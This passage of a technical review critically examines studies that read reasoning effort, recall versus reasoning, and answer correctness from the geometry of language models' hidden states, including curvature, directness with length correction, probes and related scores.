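*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording much more carefully. It used GPT-5 to write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in four languages. The resulting 2,430 texts express the same 30 patterns of logic in very different words.

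Their path runs over reasoning steps, not layers. For each step, they averaged its tokens' final-layer hidden states, so a 12-step argument gives a path of 12 points. They then compared the paths of different texts in six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| What they compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the points | 0.21–0.44 | 0.24–0.46 | 0.74–0.89 |
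| Directions of the steps | 0.15–0.19 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Curvature along the path | 0.46–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.12–0.17 |

The first two rows give average cosines and the last gives correlations. The positions mostly reflected the language of the text, while the pattern of curvature mostly reflected its logic. In the smallest Qwen3 model, shuffling the order of the steps lowered the correlation for texts with the same logic from 0.53 to 0.02.

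This is the best evidence that curvature can follow the structure of an argument across changes of vocabulary. It does not show that curvature measures difficulty, because a correlation between two profiles ignores their overall level. Doubling every value in one profile, for example, would leave the correlation unchanged. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether harder arguments had higher curvature, and they do not relate curvature to whether a model answers correctly. Their models also read finished arguments instead of working them out.

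Sentence length could also explain part of the result. The researchers used Menger curvature without rescaling the steps, so it depends on the distances between points as well as the angles. The average for a short sentence covers fewer tokens, so it is noisier and tends to lie further from the other points. If step 5 of an argument is short in English, it is probably also short in German and for other topics, so all versions of the argument would share part of their curvature profile. Shuffling the steps separately in each text would remove this similarity along with the logical order. Applying the same shuffle to every version would separate the two explanations, because the sentence lengths would still match across versions.

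### Full vectors instead of summaries

A single number such as mean curvature may lose useful information that a layer trajectory contains. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in *Truth as a Trajectory*. They gave each model a question and a candidate answer, then tried to tell from the layer trajectories whether the answer was correct.

The researchers tried several simple statistics, including two versions of curvature, total path length and step size. Step size did best, but no statistic worked consistently across four sets of questions, even though they chose their decision rules knowing the correct answers. Averaging the hidden states over tokens, as Pandey and colleagues did, made the results worse.

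Damirchi and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network on the full displacement vectors, which are what each layer adds to each token's hidden state. Unlike an angle, a displacement vector keeps the direction in which the state moved. They trained the network on one dataset and tested it on eight others. They compared it with a linear probe on the last token at the middle layer and with the same recurrent network trained on the hidden states.

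| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on | Linear probe | Displacement vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions with a supporting fact) | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

The displacement vectors beat the linear probe in all three cases, but the hidden states did even better in two of them. Much of the gain may therefore come from using every token and layer, which the probe could not do, rather than from tracking movement. The order of the vectors also helped. After training on ARC-Challenge, the recurrent network scored 79.3 percent, while a network that received the displacement vectors as an unordered collection scored 73.2 percent.

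The displacement network trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the network trained on BoolQ scored 85.1 percent. This result calls for caution, because some regularity in how the researchers presented the candidate answers might have contributed to the higher score. The task also does not separate recall from reasoning, since a model can recall a correct answer or reason its way to a wrong one.

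### A learned direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues addressed the distinction between recall and reasoning directly in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025). They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, averaged it over reasoning questions and over memory questions, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}.$$

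A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along $r$. This is a simple linear probe. The researchers took reasoning questions from school mathematics and memory questions from trivia. They also had GPT-4o rate each question in a broader exam from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning). The scores correlated with these ratings at 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the direction $r$ affects behaviour. Pandey and colleagues did not run such a test for curvature. Adding a multiple of $r$ to the hidden states at one layer raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49.0 to 53.1 percent. Subtracting it raised accuracy on the exam's memory questions from 41.1 to 48.3 percent. The gains varied widely between models, and Mistral-7B did not improve on a multilingual version of the mathematics problems.

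The weakness of this method is its labels, because GPT-4o rated the wording of each question rather than how the studied model answered it. A direction that fits these ratings could just reflect mathematical language.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. A single direction in the hidden states separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But in an earlier version of the dataset, question length alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994. After Nabi matched the groups for length, that figure dropped to 0.66. A classifier that used only the words in each question still reached 0.991, so the hidden states could have produced a perfect score while containing almost no information about reasoning.

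Nabi also tested whether the direction stays the same after further training, using a public version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A newly fitted direction again separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the original averaged only 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Nabi did not train the second model, so other differences in its training may have contributed to the change.

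With a cosine of 0.45, the old direction could still separate the two groups well, because their average scores along it would be 45 percent as far apart as along the new direction. But the old alarm threshold might no longer be suitable, so an operator would need to retest the probe after each round of training.

Rotating the hidden states does not affect the curvature of a token trajectory, which could be an advantage here. A layer trajectory would lack this advantage, because training can change each layer by a different amount. In Nabi's comparison, the two models' hidden states for the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

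Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for separate recall and reasoning components in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, they compared the model's activity on 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that seemed to specialise in one or the other. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning accuracy by 2 percent. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 percent and recall accuracy by 3 percent.

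This evidence is stronger than a correlation because each intervention damaged mainly one ability. But with 30 questions of each type, a drop of about 15 percent is four or five answers at most. The questions also differ in length. One recall example, "What is the capital of France?", has 6 words, while its reasoning counterpart has 17.

Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning. Their list of consistently specialised layers does not fit this conclusion well, because it links layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and 15 others, including 17, 19 and 25, to recall. The list therefore gives little guidance on where along a layer trajectory to look for reasoning.

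### Changing the question to detect recall

These comparisons all label a prompt by its type, but a model may have memorised the answer to a mathematics problem. A better label is whether the model's answer changes to match a slight change in the question's meaning. For example, if a problem asks for the total cost of 4 tickets at 7 dollars each and the 4 is changed to a 5, a model that works out the answer should give 35, while one that has memorised the original answer may still give 28.

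Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this test on three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They selected school mathematics problems that a model could answer without writing any reasoning, then changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the original answer for 27 to 32 percent of the changed problems when they answered directly, and for 16 to 25 percent when they could reason in writing first.

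These figures probably overstate recall. About 10 percent of the changes left the correct answer the same. The models also had ten attempts at each problem. If one match was enough to count, a model that gave the old answer by chance in 3.5 percent of attempts would do so at least once for about 30 percent of problems, since $1 - 0.965^{10} \approx 0.30$.

The researchers also reworded the problems without changing their meaning. A model that has memorised the original wording may fail on the new version, while one that works out the answer should still succeed. The models solved 70 to 86 percent of the reworded problems when answering directly in English, and nearly all of them with written reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but worked out most of them.

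Hong and colleagues ran a similar test of their reasoning direction using GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and generates 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on the new versions than on the original problems, and mild suppression slightly improved accuracy on the originals. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the originals, although all of them are classed as reasoning questions.

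To label individual cases for a monitor, researchers would need several changed versions of each question. If the model keeps giving the original answer, it is probably recalling it. If it gives the correct new answer each time, it is at least responding to the meaning of the question, but this does not prove that it reasoned much, since it may have memorised the method and only inserted the new numbers. Any other wrong answer is weak evidence either way, because the model may have tried to work out the problem and made a mistake.

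Researchers could also create recall deliberately. They could write a set of new problems, train one copy of a model to memorise the answers to half of them, and train another copy on the other half. A changed-number test would confirm which answers each copy had memorised. Every problem would then involve recall in one copy and reasoning in the other, with the same prompt. If curvature still differed consistently between recall and reasoning, the length and wording of the prompt could not be the cause.

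## Long reasoning traces and the correction for length

A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers. On a path that long, a statistic such as directness mostly reflects how much the model wrote. Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder programming problems seemed to produce much less direct paths in reasoning models, but the relationship reversed once the researchers removed the effect of length.

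### Why longer paths are less direct

Consider a random walk of $N$ steps, each of length 1, in a space with many dimensions. The path has length $N$. Because the steps are unrelated, their dot products average to zero, so the expected squared distance between the two ends is just the sum of the $N$ squared steps, which is $N$. The ends are therefore about $\sqrt{N}$ apart, and

$$D \approx \frac{\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

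Directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

$D$ falls even faster for independent points. The first and last points are about as far apart as any two neighbours, so if that distance is typically $d$, then $D \approx d/(Nd) = 1/N$, which is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0001 after 10,000. In a long text, real hidden states probably behave more like independent points, because they stay within a limited region and cannot keep drifting away from the start.

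Harder problems usually draw longer answers, so their paths would look less direct even if the model did the same kind of work at every token. Ecologists who track animals already knew of this effect, as Gjølbye and colleagues point out, but researchers studying language models had largely ignored it.

The average turning angle has no such dependence on length, since its baselines of 90 and 120 degrees hold for paths of any length. Length could still affect the angle indirectly, for example if long chains of thought contain more repetition. The researchers measured directness and curvature variability, so their results do not show how the average angle changes with difficulty.

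Length can also affect a rule for stopping a model while it reasons. *GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides a chain of thought into segments of at least 80 characters and turns each one into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. Its rule can stop the reasoning once the path has reversed direction at least eight times and its directness is 0.14 or less. If all the segments were equally similar, every turn would count as a reversal, and directness after $J$ segments would be $1/(J-1)$. The rule would then stop any such text at its tenth segment, so it may work partly as a limit on length.

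### Matched models and 1,500 problems

Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 competitive programming problems, 500 competition mathematics problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles. In a satisfiability puzzle, the solver has to decide whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition in a list. The puzzles in this set had 4 to 45 conditions.

They paired six reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same family and size, between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two of the reasoning models were paired with the same chat model, so there were 11 models in all. Four of the six were trained to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, so they are not fully independent tests.

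Each model attempted each problem five times and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers recorded every tenth hidden state at five evenly spaced layers, so a 5,000-token chain of thought gives a path of about 500 points at each layer. Their main results are medians over the five layers.

The difficulty scale was calibrated on 32 models, and leaving out any one of them hardly changed the order of the problems. The scale is probably least meaningful for satisfiability, because a model that guesses between the two possible answers will be right about half the time.

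The path covers only the text before the answer. In most of the reasoning models, special markers enclose the chain of thought. Ordinary models lack these markers, so the researchers cut their text at the first sign of an answer, such as the start of a block of code. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the cut on programming problems typically came 38 percent of the way through the output, so the path left out the program. Using the full output instead changed the corrected correlations by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.090 for ordinary models, with changes as large as 0.221 for the ordinary models. The results for ordinary models are therefore less certain, because they depend more on where the text is cut.

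For satisfiability, both the cut and the grading use the first appearance of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", ignoring case. Taken literally, this rule would treat "Let me check whether this is satisfiable" as an answer. Some of the satisfiability results could therefore depend on how a model phrases its reasoning.

*Geometry of Divergence* had a similar problem with AI agents, whose failed attempts tended to be longer. It recorded one hidden state per turn of the conversation, which removes the effect of how much the agent writes in a turn but not of how many turns it takes.

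### The reversal after correction

For each model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged the five runs of each problem and fitted a line to the results:

$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\bar{D}_i$ is the average directness for problem $i$ and $N_i$ is its average number of tokens. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of directness left over after the linear fit on length. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty.

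Suppose the line predicts a directness of 0.050 for an easy problem with a 1,000-token solution and 0.010 for a hard problem with a 10,000-token solution, and the measured values are 0.048 and 0.013. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy problem's, but more direct than its length predicts. The easy problem's path is slightly less direct than predicted, so corrected directness is higher for the hard problem.

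In programming, the median correlation between directness and difficulty among reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction for length and +0.41 after it. All six reasoning models had positive corrected correlations, while those of the ordinary models stayed near zero.

| Median corrected correlation with difficulty | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, directness | +0.41 | −0.04 |
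| Mathematics, directness | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability, directness | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Programming, curvature variability | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Satisfiability, curvature variability | −0.07 | −0.07 |

On harder programming problems, the paths were straighter for their length and bent more evenly, contrary to the intuition that hard thinking bends the path. A path can bend more evenly without bending less, though, and larger steps could also lower curvature variability without any change in the angles.

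Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, provide the cleanest comparison because they learned to reason in different ways but are paired with the same ordinary model. In a version of the analysis that measured length by the number of recorded states, the correlations after correcting for length were +0.40 and +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.14 for the ordinary model.

The reversal does not hold consistently in mathematics, although the researchers describe it as holding in all three subjects. In the same version of the analysis, the correlation went from −0.57 to +0.18 in the smallest R1 model, but it stayed negative in the 14-billion-parameter R1 model (−0.54 to −0.03) and in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model (−0.52 to −0.26). In satisfiability, the corrected correlation was about as strong in ordinary models as in reasoning models, so it does not seem to depend on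 reasoning training.

### Does the correction remove the effect of length?

The two curves that the geometry predicts, $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/N$, both fall steeply and then flatten out when plotted against $\log N$. A straight line fitted to either curve on that plot is too low for the shortest and longest paths and too high in between.

An invented example with five increasingly difficult problems shows why this matters. Each problem's path is a random walk recorded at every tenth token, so its directness depends only on length.

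| Tokens | Directness | Predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.200 | 0.186 | +0.014 |
| 4,000 | 0.050 | 0.074 | −0.024 |
| 6,250 | 0.040 | 0.056 | −0.016 |
| 16,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 | +0.007 |
| 25,000 | 0.020 | 0.000 | +0.020 |

The correction changes the rank correlation between difficulty and directness from −1 to +0.40, although difficulty affects the path only through length. A poorly fitting correction can therefore produce a reversal about as large as the one the researchers found.

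In this example, the residuals also have a correlation of +0.40 with length, but in the real programming data, the residuals for directness had little rank correlation with length. This makes a simple misfit less likely but does not rule it out, because residuals that are high for the shortest and longest traces and low for those in between can have a rank correlation with length near zero.

Curvature variability still had a moderate negative correlation with length after the correction. Because harder problems lead to longer answers, length may explain some of curvature variability's −0.52 correlation with difficulty.

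Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections. The first replaces $\log N$ with $N^{-1/2}$, which would be exact for a random walk. The second fits the logarithm of directness to the logarithm of length, which works for any power of $N$, including $1/N$. The third compares problems only with others of similar length, without assuming a particular relationship between directness and length.

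They report that, in programming, the gap in directness between reasoning and ordinary models remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. However, which models showed the strongest effect depended on the correction. The original correction's results had a rank correlation of +0.96 with those of the first alternative, −0.003 with those of the second and −0.62 with those of the third.

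The last figure, −0.62, is hard to reconcile with a clear gap between reasoning and ordinary models. If all six reasoning models ranked above all five ordinary ones under both methods, the rank correlation across the 11 models would be at least +0.5. Either the two groups overlap when the researchers compare problems of similar length, or the −0.62 covers a different set of models or subjects.

The researchers consider curvature variability more stable across corrections. But for reasoning models on programming problems, its median correlation with difficulty was −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods. If these figures are in the order the paper introduces the corrections, the effect almost disappears among problems of similar length. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because problems of similar length also tend to be similar in difficulty, which weakens any correlation.

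The evidence therefore supports some difference between reasoning and ordinary models in programming, but +0.41 is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Length also affects other geometric measures, such as the number of independent directions needed to capture most of the variation in a path's points. A path with 100 points can have at most 99 such directions, so longer paths can have more. Gjølbye and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 90 percent of the variation. For reasoning models in programming, the correlation between this count and difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction for length.

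In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) used a similar count, with a 95 percent cut-off, to separate 43 easy mathematics problems from 43 hard ones. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in three ordinary Qwen2.5 models. In the largest model, the count averaged 155 directions on easy problems and 285 on hard ones.

The study did not correct for length. It excluded answers that reached the limit of 1,200 tokens, but the remaining answers to hard problems could still be longer than those to easy ones. The result also held for the first fifth of each answer, but that fifth is longer in longer answers. A related measure that depends less on the number of points also gave higher values for hard problems, so length may not explain the whole difference.

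### Correct answers, probes and changes of approach

Models fail more often on hard problems, so failure might explain the link between difficulty and directness. To check this, Gjølbye and colleagues analysed correct and incorrect attempts separately. For reasoning models in programming, the correlation after correcting for length was +0.40 among correct attempts and +0.10 among incorrect ones. Failure therefore can't fully explain the link, but the link is much weaker when the model fails, which is when a warning would often be most useful.

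The researchers also trained linear probes to predict difficulty from hidden states. Before generation began, the probes predicted the difficulty of programming problems about equally well in reasoning and ordinary models. A better initial estimate of difficulty therefore does not fully explain the straighter paths in reasoning models.

During generation, the best probe for each reasoning model explained 22 to 37 percent of the variation in programming difficulty, after the researchers removed the effect of length from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores. Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.61, higher than the median of 0.41 for corrected directness. The probes had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on difficulty scores and reported only the best layer and position. Directness needs the length correction but no training on difficulty scores.

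To find out what the models were writing when their paths were straighter, the researchers had three small language models label every sentence. The labels included changing strategy, expressing uncertainty, correcting an error and verifying a result. The three models' labels agreed fairly well.

The four models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed strategy and expressed uncertainty more often on harder programming problems, and also when their paths were more direct after the correction for length. In the smallest of these models, changes of strategy statistically accounted for 82 percent of the link between difficulty and corrected directness, and expressions of uncertainty for 98 percent. These estimates overlap, so they are not shares of a whole, and some of those for the other models exceed 100 percent. The pattern was much weaker in QwQ-32B. In Phi-4-Reasoning, verification had the strongest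 link instead.

Changing strategy is associated with a straighter path, possibly because a model that tries something new ends further from its starting point than one that keeps returning to the same idea. The words could also affect the path directly, since a sentence such as "let me try a different approach" changes the hidden states whether or not the model is working harder. A monitor could find such sentences in the text without reading any hidden states.

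### Attempts to change the path

Gjølbye and colleagues also looked for a cause. They removed the direction that a probe had learned for difficulty from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the corrected correlation barely changed. It still barely changed when they removed further directions until a probe could no longer predict difficulty.

The researchers conclude that the difficulty direction does not contribute to the path's shape, but these tests were very unlikely to show otherwise. The model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and the researchers removed one direction in the first test and three to six in the second. Directness depends on distances across all the dimensions, so removing a few directions usually changes it little, whatever they represent.

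In another test, they added the difficulty direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model was reasoning. They used nine settings, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and repeated the test with a random direction and with one at right angles to the difficulty direction. None of the three directions consistently changed the corrected correlation.

This test is also less informative than it seems. Shifting every point by the same vector leaves directness unchanged, so directness could change only through later computation or different text. The measurements were noisy too. At the zero setting, one of the nine tested, the three versions should have been identical, but their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. The test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2.

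### Scoring a single run

The main analysis averages five runs of each problem, but a monitor works from one run at a time. For the smallest R1 model on programming problems, the researchers collected 30 runs per problem. The corrected correlation was +0.51 using all 30 runs and averaged +0.44 across random samples of five.

These two figures allow a rough estimate for one run. Suppose that a share $q$ of the variation in a single run's corrected directness belongs to the problem and the rest is noise that averages out. The correlation with $k$ runs is then

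$$\rho_k = \rho_\infty\sqrt{\frac{kq}{1+(k-1)q}},$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation without noise. The reported values give $q \approx 0.31$ and $\rho_1 \approx 0.29$. If difficulty and directness follow bell curves, a single run's score would distinguish the harder half of the problems from the easier half with an AUROC of about 0.63.

The number of tokens is a better guide to difficulty. If the relationships are roughly linear, the corrected correlation has the same sign as

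$$r_{bD} - r_{bN}\,r_{DN},$$

where $b$ is difficulty, $D$ is directness and $N$ is the logarithm of length. With $r_{bD} = -0.73$, this can be positive only if length and difficulty have a correlation above 0.73. A monitor that only counted tokens would therefore predict difficulty better than one that used directness, raw or corrected.

Corrected directness could still help predict difficulty when length is already known. Under the same assumption, its correlation of 0.41 means that it explains another 17 percent of the variation in difficulty ($0.41^2 \approx 0.17$). That figure depends on averaging five runs and assumes that the correction fully removes the effect of length. The researchers did not test whether directness also helps when next-token entropy is already known.

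A monitor also couldn't apply the correction until the final length was known, but the signal in programming appeared early. In all six reasoning models, the corrected correlation computed from only the first tenth of each chain of thought was within 0.05 of its value for the whole text. In mathematics, the correlation grew gradually over the text in three of the six models.

However, a monitor cannot detect when a model has written a tenth of its text. The first tenth is also 100 tokens of a 1,000-token text and 2,000 tokens of a 20,000-token one, so even the short paths differ in length. A better test would use the first 500 tokens of every run, so that all the paths would have the same number of steps and need no length correction.

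An early signal may also reflect the problem more than what the model is doing with it. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct from the hidden states of the first four tokens. The data came from 128 mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had attempted 256 times each. Across problems, the probe separated correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing, so the probe had mostly learned which problems were easy.

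Bulut also tested 15 simple statistics from the first 512 tokens of runs by two other small models. The statistics included entropy, surprisal and how much the hidden state changed from one token to the next. Adding them to a prediction based on the problem alone raised the AUROC for eventual success from 0.83 to 0.85, an increase well within the margin of error. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

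*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also suggests that signs of success appear later in the reasoning. It finds that correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths at first and diverge towards the end, when the path predicts whether the answer will be correct with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

Gjølbye and colleagues average over the runs of each problem, so their main results can show only differences between problems. But effort can also vary between runs of the same problem. A model might recognise the solution in one run and work it out step by step in another, and both runs would have the same difficulty score.

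The archive of hidden states is public and includes repeated attempts at the same problem. Other researchers could compare these attempts over the same number of tokens, without generating new text, and check whether paths differ between runs that settle on an answer early and runs that settle late. That would come closer to measuring effort than a correlation with difficulty does.

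## Other scores of effort read from a running model

Several research groups have designed scores to show how hard a language model is working, and a monitor could use any of them instead of curvature. The main ones measure how far hidden states move between tokens, how deep in the network a prediction settles, and how much the full model's prediction differs from that of a shallow shortcut.

### How far the hidden states move

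Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, introduced StALT, short for "spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition". It combines two distances. With $h_t^l$ as the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, they are

$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l} = \|h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\|, \qquad \Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l} = \|h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\|.$$

The first is a step in a token trajectory and the second a step in a layer trajectory. For each token, StALT averages the first distance over all the layers, giving more weight to layers where the second is large:

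$$s_t = \sum_l w_{t,l}\,\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l}, \qquad w_{t,l} = \frac{e^{\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l}}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,k}}}.$$

The score for the whole text is the average of $s_t$ over every token except the first, which has no predecessor.

In practice, StALT is the step length at whichever layer changes the token most. Suppose the representations in a three-layer model move by 4, 6 and 10 between two tokens, and the layers change the second token by 1, 2 and 5. StALT weights the three movements by about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, so this token contributes 9.7, close to the third layer's movement of 10. In ten tests, giving all the weight to the layer that changes the token most changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

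The researchers tested whether StALT could distinguish correct from incorrect answers in five reasoning models and two ordinary models. Correct answers generally scored higher in the reasoning models, with the largest gaps in mathematics. The gaps were smaller and less consistent in the ordinary models. The table gives average AUROCs for the reasoning models, with token count reversed so that shorter answers score higher.

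| Questions | Qwen3, StALT | Qwen3, token count | Two other models, StALT | Two other models, token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Science and engineering exams (MMLU-Pro) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Other exams, such as law and history (MMLU-Pro) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

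StALT did slightly better than token count in the Qwen3 family, where the researchers first noticed the pattern. In the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, token count did better on every set of questions.

Furuya and Tanimura grouped answers of similar length to check whether StALT was just measuring length. StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, but they report this test only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

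They also interpret StALT's weaker result on subjects such as law and history as a sign that it reflects reasoning more than recall. But token count also became less informative on those subjects (from 0.75 to 0.68 in Qwen3), so the difference between subjects may have little to do with hidden states.

One of their side experiments shows that direction carries much of the signal, which is more encouraging for curvature than they suggest. They replaced the distance between neighbouring hidden states with cosine similarity, which ignores size. The AUROC on GSM8K fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 in the Qwen3 models, and they concluded that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement. But similarity goes down when distance goes up, so the score needs to be reversed. The reversed score has an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on GSM8K, about the same as StALT, and 0.64 to 0.67 on MATH-500, somewhat below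 StALT. The experiment doesn't test curvature itself, which compares two steps rather than two states.

### Changing how much the model has to reason

Furuya and Tanimura also tried to change the amount of reasoning directly, using Qwen3-4B and 472 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. StALT was lowest in the base model, higher in the fully trained model with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on. On GPQA-Diamond, however, StALT was highest with thinking off and fell back to the base model's level with thinking on, even though thinking nearly tripled the length of the output and made the answers much more accurate. Someone using StALT to monitor effort would therefore have inferred that the model was reasoning less with thinking on. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long stretches of recall dilute the average.

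In another experiment, the researchers put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Average StALT fell when the model received half the solution, but returned almost to its original level when the model received the full solution. They point out that StALT fell among both correct and incorrect answers, and that the overall average recovered only because more answers were correct.

That pattern can arise without any change in StALT. Suppose two correct answers score 10 and 12, averaging 11, and two incorrect ones score 4 and 8, averaging 6. If help turns the answer scoring 8 into a correct one, the averages fall to 10 and 4, although no score has changed. Comparing scores on the same problem with and without the solution would avoid this. The drop with half a solution is better evidence, because the overall average fell too.

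Finally, they trained the model on solutions to the same problems. StALT fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly, as expected if the model had begun to rely on memory. But StALT is an unscaled distance, so it would also fall if training made the hidden states smaller.

### How late a prediction settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure effort by how many layers the model needs to reach its prediction. They use the logit lens to get a predicted distribution $p_{t,l}$ from each layer, then compare it with the final layer's distribution $p_{t,L}$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

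$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and it counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15 percent of the network. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the text.

Suppose only two words are possible and the final layer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The token counts as settled by an earlier layer that gives 0.5 and 0.5, where the divergence is 0.15 bits, but not by one that gives 0.1 and 0.9, where it is 0.53 bits. With this threshold, a token is "deep" only if the early layers' predictions are very different from the final layer's. Once a token has settled, it still counts as settled if a later layer changes the prediction again.

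Chen and colleagues tested eight model settings on three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, with 25 answers per question. For each of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.594 for reversed token count, 0.605 for the best confidence measure and 0.571 for reversed entropy.

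Averaging within groups inflates these correlations, because it removes most of the noise and leaves only five points. The deep-thinking ratio's lead over token count also depends on one model setting, GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level, which is the only one where longer answers were sometimes more accurate. Without that setting, the average correlation is 0.75 for reversed token count and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio.

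The ratio may still help in choosing between attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers per problem, kept the half with the highest ratio in the first 50 tokens and took a majority vote. In the two models they tested, this was at least as accurate as a vote among all 48 and used about half as many tokens. The gains in accuracy were small. On one competition, accuracy rose from 92.7 to 94.7 percent, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

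The deep-thinking ratio has a more basic problem as a measure of effort, which is that it doesn't account for the length of the answer. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B, its answers became more accurate but the ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and so does less work on each one. In one of their examples, a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens had a ratio of 13.9 percent, and a correct answer of 3,725 tokens to the same question had a ratio of 19.0 percent. The correct answer took more effort as measured by the ratio, but the wrong answer contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, roughly five times the correct answer's 710.

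### What a shallow shortcut misses

Some language models have a small extra prediction head, which developers add to improve training or speed up generation. It sees the current token and the full model's hidden states for earlier tokens, but not the full model's work on the current one. In *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), the score is the divergence between the two predictions. If the full model gives the $i$-th possible token a probability of $p_i$ and the shallow head gives it $q_i$, then

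$$\text{MTD} = \sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the shallow head and the full model both give two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0 and the full model's extra layers have made no difference. If the shallow head instead gives each word 0.5 while the full model's probabilities stay the same, the score is 0.53 bits.

Unlike the other groups, Herrmann and colleagues tested their score on tasks that separate recall from inference. They trained small models to recite memorised sequences, continue text in one of ten artificial languages learned in training, work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from the prompt, predict random tokens, and copy repeated passages. The divergence was high only for unfamiliar languages. Among these, it rose with the complexity of the rules (a correlation of 0.52 after controlling for how predictable the text was).

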